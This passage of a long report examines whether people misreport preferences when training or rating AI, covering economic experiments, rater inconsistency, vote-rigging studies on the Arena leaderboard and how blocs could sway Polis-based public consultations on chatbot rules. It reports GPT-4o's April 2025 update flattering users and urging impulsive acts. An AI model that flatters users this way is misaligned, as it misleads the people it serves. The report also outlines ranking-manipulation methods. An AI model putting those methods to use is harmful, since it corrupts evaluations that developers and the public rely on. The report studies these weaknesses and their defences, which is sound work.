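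| Experiment and training group | People in training group | People in control group | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, would meet the AI | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| Second, would meet the AI | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Second, only others would meet it | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

These effects are moderate by the usual conventions. The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly, so the effect did not depend on people expecting to benefit themselves. Treiman and colleagues note that participants may still have hoped others would do the same for them.

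Acting fairly cost participants very little. The researchers paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might behave differently with larger sums at stake. The webcam picture also complicates the results, because people who feel watched may act more fairly whether or not they care about the AI.

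Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same pattern across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently, which they interpret as a habit.

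This persistence is hard to explain as strategy, because someone who rejected $2 only to train the AI should have started accepting it once the training ended. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

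A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), reports three experiments with a sharper conflict between fairness and profit. The AI learned how to respond to offers instead of how to make them. Participants who would later make offers to that AI still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them.

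Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied on intuition more than deliberation. The result counts against the idea that participants were working out how to earn the most. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people who value fairness for its own sake trained the AI deliberately, because such people may want an AI that refuses unfair offers.

### When one person's data hardly count

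Participants in the ultimatum game could make the AI proposer more generous without taking anything from another person. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, studied a situation in which one person's gain was often another's loss. They paired students in Frankfurt and let one member of each pair, the "dictator", choose 30 times between two ways of dividing money. An algorithm trained on such choices then made a 31st choice, which counted as much toward the pair's earnings from this part of the experiment as the first 30 combined.

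The groups differed in how much each dictator's data counted and whom the algorithm's choice affected.

| Dictator's share of the training data | Whose money the algorithm divided | Dictators |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Their own pair's | 34 |
| 100% | Another pair's | 30 |
| 50% | Their own pair's and another pair's | 34 |
| 1% | Their own pair's | 29 |

Dictators who supplied half or 1% of the algorithm's training data chose selfishly more often than those who supplied all of it. Among those who supplied all of it, choices did not differ significantly according to whose money the algorithm divided. Klockmann and colleagues therefore attribute the selfishness to a weaker sense of responsibility rather than to the smaller financial return from training the algorithm well. With about 30 dictators in each group, the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

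If this carries over to chatbots, the typical rater, who supplies a tiny fraction of the comparisons, will feel little responsibility for the result. The finding is also the opposite of what one kind of gaming would produce. A person who wants to pull an average towards fairness has to exaggerate more as the number of other contributors grows, but these dictators became less generous when others contributed. However, generosity cost the dictators money, while exaggerating a chatbot rating is free.

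*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a companion experiment with 161 dictators, some of whom were told that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future pair. Neither this knowledge nor an extra payment equal to half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator changed their behaviour. The dictators chose fairer splits only when there was also a 50% chance that the payment would depend on the future receiver's earnings instead.

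The two teams made different comparisons, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that people turn down money to train an AI for others. Treiman and colleagues tested whether people act differently when they learn that they are training an AI. Everyone in Klockmann and colleagues' Frankfurt experiments knew that from the start, and the experiments tested the effect of having the training affect more people.

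None of these experiments used a language model or gave raters a stake in what a shared chatbot tells other people. The diffused-pivotality study comes closest, because it had a real algorithm, real money and a conflict of interest. But it had no control group that made the same choices without training the algorithm, so it cannot show whether dictators distorted their choices to influence the algorithm.

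In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Many of those users were probably vandals, which would make this sabotage rather than strategic misreporting.

### Is an aspirational answer a misreport?

Suppose someone would normally accept $2 out of $10 but rejects it when an AI is learning from the choice. On one view, the rejection is a misreport, because the person's ordinary behaviour shows their true preference. A developer who used the rejection to predict which offers people accept in everyday life would get the wrong answer.

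On another view, a person who rejects $2 when an AI is learning from them is expressing an opinion about what the AI should offer, even if they would otherwise accept the money because it is better than nothing. Both choices can be sincere, just as someone who still smokes can sincerely want a chatbot to encourage people to quit.

The second view fits better when a developer asks how a model should behave, because the relevant preference is then about the model's behaviour. Someone who asks for the behaviour they want from the model reports honestly, even if they don't meet the same standard themselves. They misreport strategically if they ask for something they don't want in order to shift the result. For example, they might reject $4 offers they consider fair because they expect other people to be too lenient.

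In the second ultimatum-game experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, apparently because they rejected more offers of $4. This is weak evidence that they exaggerated to make the AI more generous, but they may simply have applied a stricter standard of fairness. There was no such difference in the first experiment.

One way to separate sincere answers from strategic ones is to ask what people would choose if they alone decided how the model behaves. They would have no reason to exaggerate, because there would be no other answers to offset. The dictators who supplied all of the algorithm's training data were in roughly this position, and they were more generous than those who shared the job. This suggests that people who act fairly when an AI is learning from them are often sincere. The evidence is not conclusive, because being in sole charge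 may itself make people more careful about what they ask for.

The developer's purpose also matters, as in Coyne's distinction between treating raters as evidence and treating them as authorities. A user might enjoy flattery but give flattering answers low ratings because they think chatbots shouldn't flatter people. Those ratings would mislead a developer trying to predict which answers users will enjoy. But if the developer has asked users to decide how the chatbot should behave, the ratings are what it asked for, and they are a better guide than a record of which answers the user lingered over.

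Aspirational answers also carry a risk, because people may set standards for others that they would not accept for themselves. Neither the ultimatum-game study nor the diffused-pivotality study found this double standard, but both dealt with dividing small sums of money, where most people have similar ideas of fairness. People might be much more willing to impose their standards on others on questions of sex, religion or drugs.

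### Telling strategy from inconsistency

All of this assumes that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters often gave different answers to almost the same question. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the same person rated two near-identical items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

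In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, about 29% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to identical text. They classified 25 as having no real opinion behind them and 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot. The researchers had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't mean that most ratings have no real opinion behind them. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement of what a rater could plausibly care about.

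Inconsistent raters can be mistaken for strategic ones when their ratings are also higher or lower than other people's. Nobody has a strategic reason to rate a greeting 10 one day and 100 another. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and a suspicious developer might take them for a group lobbying for a more permissive model. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

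Researchers could also mistake a framing effect for strategic behavior. Telling people that an AI is learning from them changes the context of the question, and people without a settled view may form one from whatever the context brings to mind. A webcam and a reminder about training could easily make people think of fairness, so the ultimatum-game results might be a framing effect. That would fit Kool's doubt that participants were thinking ahead. The music results are harder to explain this way, because listeners changed which signals they used in line with what they had heard about the algorithm.

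A developer can separate these explanations better by changing the conditions than by looking for odd ratings.

| What the developer changes | If the rater has no stable opinion | If the rater is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question a week later | The answer often changes | The answer stays much the same |
| Rewords the question without changing its meaning | The answer may change | The answer stays much the same |
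| Says that the ratings will not train a model | There is no consistent shift away from any agenda | The answer moves towards the honest one |
| Uses the median instead of the average | There is no consistent shift | Exaggeration falls, if the rater understands the rule |

Suppose a developer recruits people with strong views on gun control to score a chatbot's answer on the subject twice, a week apart. It randomly assigns them to two groups, telling one that the scores are only for research and the other that the scores will train a public chatbot. The research group's scores average 60 and the training group's average 45. In both groups, a typical person's two scores differ by 20 points. That 20-point difference measures inconsistency, while the 15-point gap between the groups measures how people respond to the prospect of training a model.

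A third group could help explain that gap. The developer would tell each member of this group that their score alone will determine how the chatbot answers. If their scores also average 45, the lower score probably reflects what people want from a public chatbot. If they average 60, the training group was probably exaggerating to outweigh other people.

The developer would need separate groups for this, because people who have trained an AI may not return to their usual behaviour when the training stops. Participants would also have to believe what the developer told them. A committed campaigner might suspect that the "research only" scores would be used for training anyway, and lie whichever group they were in.

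## How far coordinated ratings can move chatbot rankings and trained models

The people in these experiments acted alone, and one person's ratings rarely change much. Real systems collect ratings from a great many people, some of whom may want the same thing. They are more likely to misreport under the four conditions set out at the start: a stake in the outcome, some idea of how reports count, enough influence, and a low risk of detection. Hired raters, chatbot users and visitors to ranking sites differ on all four.

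### Who may rate, and how the ratings count

The table compares hired raters with ChatGPT users and voters on Arena, which older studies call Chatbot Arena or LMArena. The entries for ChatGPT users are based on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and those for Arena voters are based on Arena's *FAQ* and *Leaderboard Changelog*.

| | Hired raters | ChatGPT users | Arena voters |
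|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rate | People the developer or a contractor selects | Anyone who uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Anyone, as often as they like |
| What they know | Their instructions, but usually little about how their answers change the model | That OpenAI uses ratings in training and testing, but not how much they count | The scoring method and the current ranking, but not which models they are comparing until they have voted |
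| How ratings count | Developers seldom publish the details | As one reward signal among several | Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together |
| Screening | Sometimes by agreement with the developer's own answers | OpenAI's account describes none | Filters for repeated prompts, revealed identities and unusual voting patterns |

Hired raters have the least opportunity to steer a model, because the developer chooses the questions and can check the answers. Developers publish little about these checks, so it is unclear how thorough they are.

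ChatGPT users have more freedom, but they can't see what effect a click had, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives the clicks. A group trying to change the model this way would have little way to tell whether it was working.

Arena's voters come closest to meeting all four conditions. Arena tells them in *How It Works* that their votes shape the public ranking and that developers receive some of their feedback. Because the ranking is public, a group can also see whether its votes are having any effect. The people who care most are probably those who work for a developer, invest in it or are fans of its models, rather than people with strong views about how AI should behave. Arena guards against them mainly by hiding the models' names and counting only votes cast before it reveals the names.

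### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can help change a model even when nobody is gaming them. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours.

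OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the new reward signal from users' clicks, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift towards flattery worse.

Testing also failed to catch the flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same clicks, so they are poorly suited to finding a fault that the clicks reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. The company later promised to let such concerns block a launch and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

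Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users lied or coordinated. Someone who clicks thumbs-up because they enjoy praise is reporting a real preference, even if they would regret it later. The account is good evidence that many users' clicks can affect a widely used model, but it doesn't establish how large the effect was. OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an "early assessment". A deliberate campaign with an unpopular aim would also be harder, because its ratings would have to outweigh those of honest users, whereas the honest users in this case apparently had similar preferences.

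### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

On Arena, people can try to promote a model by voting for it regardless of what they think of its answers. Three studies from 2025 estimated how well this would work, using copies of past votes to avoid disturbing the live ranking.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that roughly a thousand votes could alter a chatbot leaderboard's ranking if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. Hiding the models' names would not prevent this, because the simulated attacker could identify which model wrote an answer more than 95% of the time.

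In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that hundreds of false votes could raise a model's ranking. They tested this by adding false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones, covering 129 models. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also slightly changes the standing of the model an attacker wants to promote. An attacker who takes this into account can use every vote to help that model.

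The two estimates also count different things. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes on comparisons that include the promoted model. Arena had more than 190 models at the time, and each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker would have to go through many others to find one with the promoted model. Min and colleagues count those too, and find that moving up one place takes over 10,000 comparisons for a low-ranked model and over 20,000 for a high-ranked one. The thousand-vote figure therefore greatly understates the work such an attack requires.

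The figure of hundreds of votes also calls for caution, because Min and colleagues mostly promoted older models, which started at around 92nd place on average. In an idealised test with 20,000 false votes, these models rose about 10 places. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the average gain was three to five places. Moving from 92nd to 82nd matters much less to a developer than moving from second to first, and may be much easier.

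Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used 55,000 real votes on 64 models to test how three of the models fared when a fixed share of the votes was bad. In one test, 10% of the votes were random, as if from visitors who didn't care. In the other, 10% came from people promoting the model being tested.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with 10% random votes | Rank with 10% promoting it |
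|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models rose five places and another fell five. When that 10% came from promoters voting deliberately, all three rose. But 10% is a large share, about 5,500 votes even in this small dataset. When promoters cast only 1% of the votes, two of the models rose by two or three places and the third fell by two.

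Arena is now far larger, and reported in 2026 that it had collected more than 82 million votes. Almost no group could cast a tenth of them. New models are more exposed, because a group's effect on a model's ranking depends on its share of the votes on that model. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site can list a model once it has 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more.

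### Near-ties at the top

A few votes can change the order mainly because many models are almost tied. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the models in 7th to 10th place had scores between 1,501 and 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's results. On the scale Arena has used, a lead of 2 points means voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 50.3% of the time.

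Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Another 58 wins would raise its score by 2 points. But with 10,000 votes, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. It would take more than 400 extra wins to put the model far enough ahead of an equally good rival that their margins of error no longer overlapped.

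Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, measured the fragility of chatbot rankings without assuming that anyone had cheated. They searched for the votes that the ranking depended on most, and found that removing 0.003% of all votes could change which model came first. Rankings from MT-bench, where expert raters compare answers to carefully written questions, were much harder to change.

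Reversing votes has an even larger effect than removing them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top-ranked model by reversing three of about 57,000 Arena votes. Reversing 15 of 109,892 basketball results also changed the top team, so the problem extends beyond chatbots. Overturning a ranking by more than the margin of error took 13 times as many changes on average, and up to 30 changes chosen at random hardly affected the overall order.

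Arena voters cannot delete or reverse other people's votes, so these two studies are more useful for interpreting a ranking than for judging how easy it is to attack. A developer who picks the higher-scoring of two nearly tied versions may be relying on a handful of votes, whether or not those votes were honest.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) links Arena's weakness to its Bradley-Terry scores, which share the faults of the Borda count. It tested strategic voting, strategic entry of models and strategic choice of prompts on Arena data, and found the ranking vulnerable to all three. Moving the live ranking would probably take more effort, because the dataset was smaller than Arena's full record and the main results assume that attackers can recognise the models.

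### What has happened outside simulations

None of these studies documents a group using its votes to raise a model in the live ranking. The closest is a test on 13 October 2024, in which Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the site's bot checks. They made every vote a tie to avoid favouring any model. The test showed that the checks could fail at that time, but not that anyone had exploited the weakness.

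There is better evidence of a problem with the models developers enter. In spring 2025, Meta entered Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the publicly available version to the site and updated its policy. The voters may all have been honest, but they were judging a different model from the one the public could download.

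Developers can also gain from private testing, because Arena lets them try several unreleased versions under code names and then decide which to release. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be almost 8 points above that version's true level, which is more than the 7 points between first and second place in November 2026. Arena reduces this advantage by marking the score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes.

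### Defences on ranking sites

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues studied Arena, it already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and malicious-user detection. They worked with the site's developers on further measures, including logins and an extra bot check, and concluded that the defences would make an attack substantially more expensive.

Arena has since added more filters. One, strengthened in July 2025, limits how often the same prompt can count and removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which a user tries to get the models to reveal their identity, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, and the rankings barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, because large-scale gaming of a kind the filters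 can catch would probably have caused a bigger change, but it provides no evidence about gaming that the filters miss.

Some distortions that look like loyalty are probably innocent. Arena turns some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. It found that votes in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the person had been talking to. Since May 2026, it has corrected its scores for both biases.

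Min and colleagues tested three defences in their simulations. Temporarily suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one crude attack. A statistical test for abnormal voters worked well at first but became much less reliable once the simulated attacker adapted to it. The third defence discarded votes that went against the existing scores, and at its strictest setting cut the gain from about 10 places to six or seven.

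A filter that discards every vote against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time would also discard honest votes. If people prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the filter would throw out the other 25% of votes, and the favourite would appear to win every comparison between the two. If the weaker model later improved, the filter would hide much of the improvement.

Disagreement with other voters isn't a reliable sign of bad faith. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed very little even with clear criteria and as much time as they wanted. An attacker could hide among such disagreements, and a filter strict enough to catch the attacker would also remove conscientious voters.

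Other sites are stricter about who can vote. TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech systems, requires an account that is at least 30 days old and scores each vote for signs of abuse. It records suspicious votes but leaves them out of the ranking without telling the voter, so attackers can't easily learn which votes counted, and neither can honest voters whose votes were wrongly excluded.

Arena may be reluctant to go as far, because it depends on having many voters and tedious voting could put them off. It has more than 10 million users a month and sells evaluations based on their feedback to companies, including the developers it ranks. Arena reported annualized revenue of $100 million in 2026. This business also gives it a strong reason to keep the ranking credible.

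Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what users do, such as downloading a file, retrying a request or expressing disapproval. This is harder to game than a vote for people who don't know which actions count. But Arena publishes the definitions of its signals, and listeners in the music-player experiment changed similar behaviour after learning what the algorithm would use.

### When a small group steers a trained model

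False votes on Arena might also reach a model's training, because the site gives developers conversation data from its tests of their unreleased models. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when users coordinate the data they supply to steer a system that learns from it. The aim need not be malicious. One study drew on #DeclineNow, a campaign in which DoorDash couriers turned down low-paid deliveries to raise the pay the app offered.

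Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed the basic theory for a single group acting on a classifier, a system that sorts items into categories. A good classifier gives each kind of item its most common label in the training data. A small group can therefore succeed by concentrating on a kind of item that few other people label.

Suppose a library trains a classifier on 100,000 genre labels from its readers. A book club supplies 1,000 of them, or 1%, all labelling climate novels as science fiction. Other readers have labelled climate novels only 600 times, always as fantasy, so the classifier learns to label climate novels as science fiction. If other readers had labelled them as fantasy 5,000 times, the classifier would have learned that label instead.

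Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the theory to several groups. In simplified form, a group can count on success for a given kind of item if

group's share of the data × fraction of its data on that item > opposition from other groups + opposition from everyone else + a margin for error.

The margin covers chance and the classifier's imperfections. In the library, the left side is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The opposition from everyone else is 600 out of 100,000, or 0.006, so the club succeeds if the margin is below 0.004.

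Other groups can change the result. A second club that also files climate novels under science fiction would help the first. If it instead filed them under romance 1,100 times, "romance" would win with only 41% of the labels for those books.

Groups can also unintentionally interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that sorted CVs by occupation, with two simulated groups each trying to influence how it classified certain CVs. Some groups that succeeded almost every time when acting alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when the other group acted too. In a second set of experiments, on film recommendations, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

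These results carry over to chatbots only loosely. ChatGPT users choose both what to ask and how to rate the answer, so they have some of the control the theory assumes. But a developer combines their ratings with other reward signals, and a chatbot writes whole answers instead of choosing from a short list of labels. The theory also usually assumes that a group's members start with the same kind of data as everyone else, which is unlikely for a group of campaigners.

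*LLM Hypnosis* showed in experiments that feedback from ordinary users can, by itself, alter a trained model's behaviour. None of this research provides evidence that a group has done this to a commercial chatbot.

A developer could limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. Battiloro and colleagues cite a finding that differential privacy, a training method that does this to protect privacy, can make collective action less effective. But such a limit would probably also weaken the influence of honest people who know about an uncommon subject. If 300 nurses give a thumbs-down to a chatbot's answers about a rarely used drug, they may be running a campaign, or the answers may be wrong. The ratings would look much the same either way, so the developer would have to check the answers.

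## Public consultations on AI values and the organised groups that could capture them

A developer that consults the public about an AI system's rules can choose who takes part, what they see and how much of the result to use, whereas ranking sites and feedback buttons accept ratings from anyone. The best-known consultations, by Anthropic and OpenAI, each involved about 1,000 recruited people, and there is no documented case of an organised group capturing either. Organised groups have overwhelmed more open processes elsewhere, and a developer might face the same problem if it let everyone take part.

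### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults representative of the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers required participants to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this requirement had attracted more spam.

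Participants used Polis, an open-source program for large consultations. It showed them short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and they voted to agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a list of principles couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The organisers then ranked the remaining statements by a measure of agreement across opinion groups. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose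 the response that...", which produced 75 principles.

Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well at language and mathematics, and raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, but some effects were easy to see. For example, one public principle was "Choose the response that is least scary", and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined and the other model wrote one.

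The experiment did not commit Anthropic to using the results in its products, and the company itself chose what to adopt. When it announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution.

### How a tenth of the participants can block a statement

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and the 1,002 Americans fell into two. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains that the software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. *Opinion Groups*, a guide by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says that the groups help people find common ground with those who think differently.

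The ranking used a measure called group-aware consensus, which comes from Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*. For a statement s,

GAC(s) = the product, over all opinion groups g, of P(agree | g, s),

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on s. With two groups, the score is one group's rate of agreement multiplied by the other's. It is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. The purpose is to stop a majority from imposing principles that a smaller group strongly opposes. In the experiment, the median score was 0.70, and the 95 ideas came from statements that scored at least 0.723.

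Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a chatbot should present both sides of political disputes. A bloc of 100 people votes no, and 90% of the other 900 vote yes, so overall support is 81%. The proposal's score depends on which opinion group Polis puts the bloc in.

| Where the bloc is | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no bloc | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
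| Split evenly between two groups of 500 | 81% | 81% | 0.66 |
| In group B with 100 other people | 90% | 45% | 0.41 |
| Alone in group B | 90% | 0% | 0 |

The statement passes the 0.723 cut-off only when there is no bloc. Polis adjusts its estimates for small samples, so in practice the last score would be slightly above zero. The formula gives each group equal weight regardless of size, so 100 people in their own group have as much weight as the other 900 together.

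Even fewer people may be enough. Suppose Polis finds a natural group of 100, and 90 of them would honestly agree with a statement that also has 90% support in the other group. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If ten of those 90 withhold their agreement, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off. They can do this by voting "pass", which lowers the rate of agreement as much as voting against the statement.

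Getting a statement adopted is much harder than blocking one. If every member of the bloc supports a statement but only 10% of the other group does, it scores 0.1. However, the organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, so by blocking one statement, a bloc could make room for an already popular one just below the cutoff.

A bloc that opposes only one statement usually wouldn't get its own group, because Polis sorts people by all their votes. Its members would have to vote like one another and unlike everyone else on many statements. If they did this by misreporting their views on statements they didn't care about, they could gain a veto over the one they did care about. The formula would give the same score if the 100 people really did have unusual views, in which case the veto would be working as intended.

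Blocs can also gain influence by voting more often. Participants in the experiment cast about 38 votes each, so 900 ordinary participants would cast about 125 votes on each of 275 statements. If 100 bloc members voted on every statement, they would cast 44% of the votes on each one, despite being a tenth of the participants. Even if Polis split the bloc evenly between two groups, the statement about political disputes would have only 50% support in each and score 0.25. A limit on votes per person would prevent this.

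### OpenAI's study and its successors

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Spec or vote on its rules.

OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, to find out where the Spec differed from public opinion. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher then read the responses and proposed changes to the Spec based on the disagreements. Separately, a language model drafted changes based on the disagreements and tested whether they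 brought the rankings closer to people's own.

OpenAI's internal review accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they affected rules high in the Spec's hierarchy, especially those that users and businesses can't override. The reviewers also considered risks that people judging one answer at a time might miss, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and that a process with so many automated steps might not have enough legitimacy.

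An organised group would have found this study hard to manipulate. Its members would have had to be recruited, see the right prompts, and rank the answers so that a researcher or a language model inferred the rule they wanted. The rule would then have had to pass a review by people who could reject it.

OpenAI published more material from the same study in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, depending on how strongly they wanted the model to avoid or meet each one. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. In one version of the scoring, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A new criterion that one person writes and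 rates 10 has the same weight.

That rule would strongly reward exaggeration if the scores determined how a model behaved. But Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria as research data and said that they didn't represent OpenAI's views, so participants had little to gain from exaggerating. The researchers also used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria, and a second version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

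Other developers' work in 2026 has not given the public a binding vote either. Anthropic staff led the writing of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in January, with contributions and feedback from external reviewers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. Such discussions have no vote count to manipulate, but a group can gain influence by being invited and making a persuasive case. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of how to train models for people who disagree. The participants did not choose any model's rules.

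### Protection from blocs and the claim to public authority

The way participants are recruited probably protects these consultations more than any rule for counting their answers. If a campaign's supporters make up 1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten of them. Those ten won't know who the others are, whereas the members of Boston's parents' group met before every admissions season. The protection is weaker if the survey company recruits from online panels that people volunteer for, because a campaign could ask its supporters to join one, or a person could join under several names.

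Moderation stops a group from gaining influence by submitting the same idea hundreds of times, and the developer can reject whatever gets through. But any decision that can stop an organised group can also remove an honest opinion. Huang and colleagues list many points at which their own judgement affected the result, including which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to reword the statements that passed it. They tried to limit this effect by having several people work independently, and they published the anonymised votes so that others could check the calculations.

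Leaving out disputed statements also gives the developer more control. The participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, so neither that statement nor its opposite became a principle. An organised group that blocks a statement therefore doesn't get the opposite rule. The model's behaviour on that question then depends on the remaining principles and the rest of its training. The constitution also did not say how to settle conflicts between principles, which left the trade-offs to the model.

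*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because a minority could block a popular statement and Anthropic could ignore the outcome. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes the broader point that technologists who promise to save democracy also promote a particular idea of democracy. In Polis, for example, participants vote on one another's statements but don't have to answer one another's arguments.

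OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as helping to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. A company that can reject the feedback cannot fairly say that the public decided. In Coyne's terms, it treats participants as evidence of what people want, even if it describes them as having authority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* similarly complains that Claude's constitution puts Anthropic above everyone else and appears to settle questions that belong to democratic institutions.

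*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that AI governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable. The Polis experiment did fairly well on the first two for American adults, since it used a representative sample and published its data. It did much less for accountability, because participants couldn't make Anthropic adopt their principles. A developer could be more accountable and still keep its veto if it promised in advance to adopt every statement above a stated score, except those it rejects publicly and with reasons. An organised bloc would then have more to gain, so the developer would also need to be surer of who was voting.

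### When language models read the answers or write them

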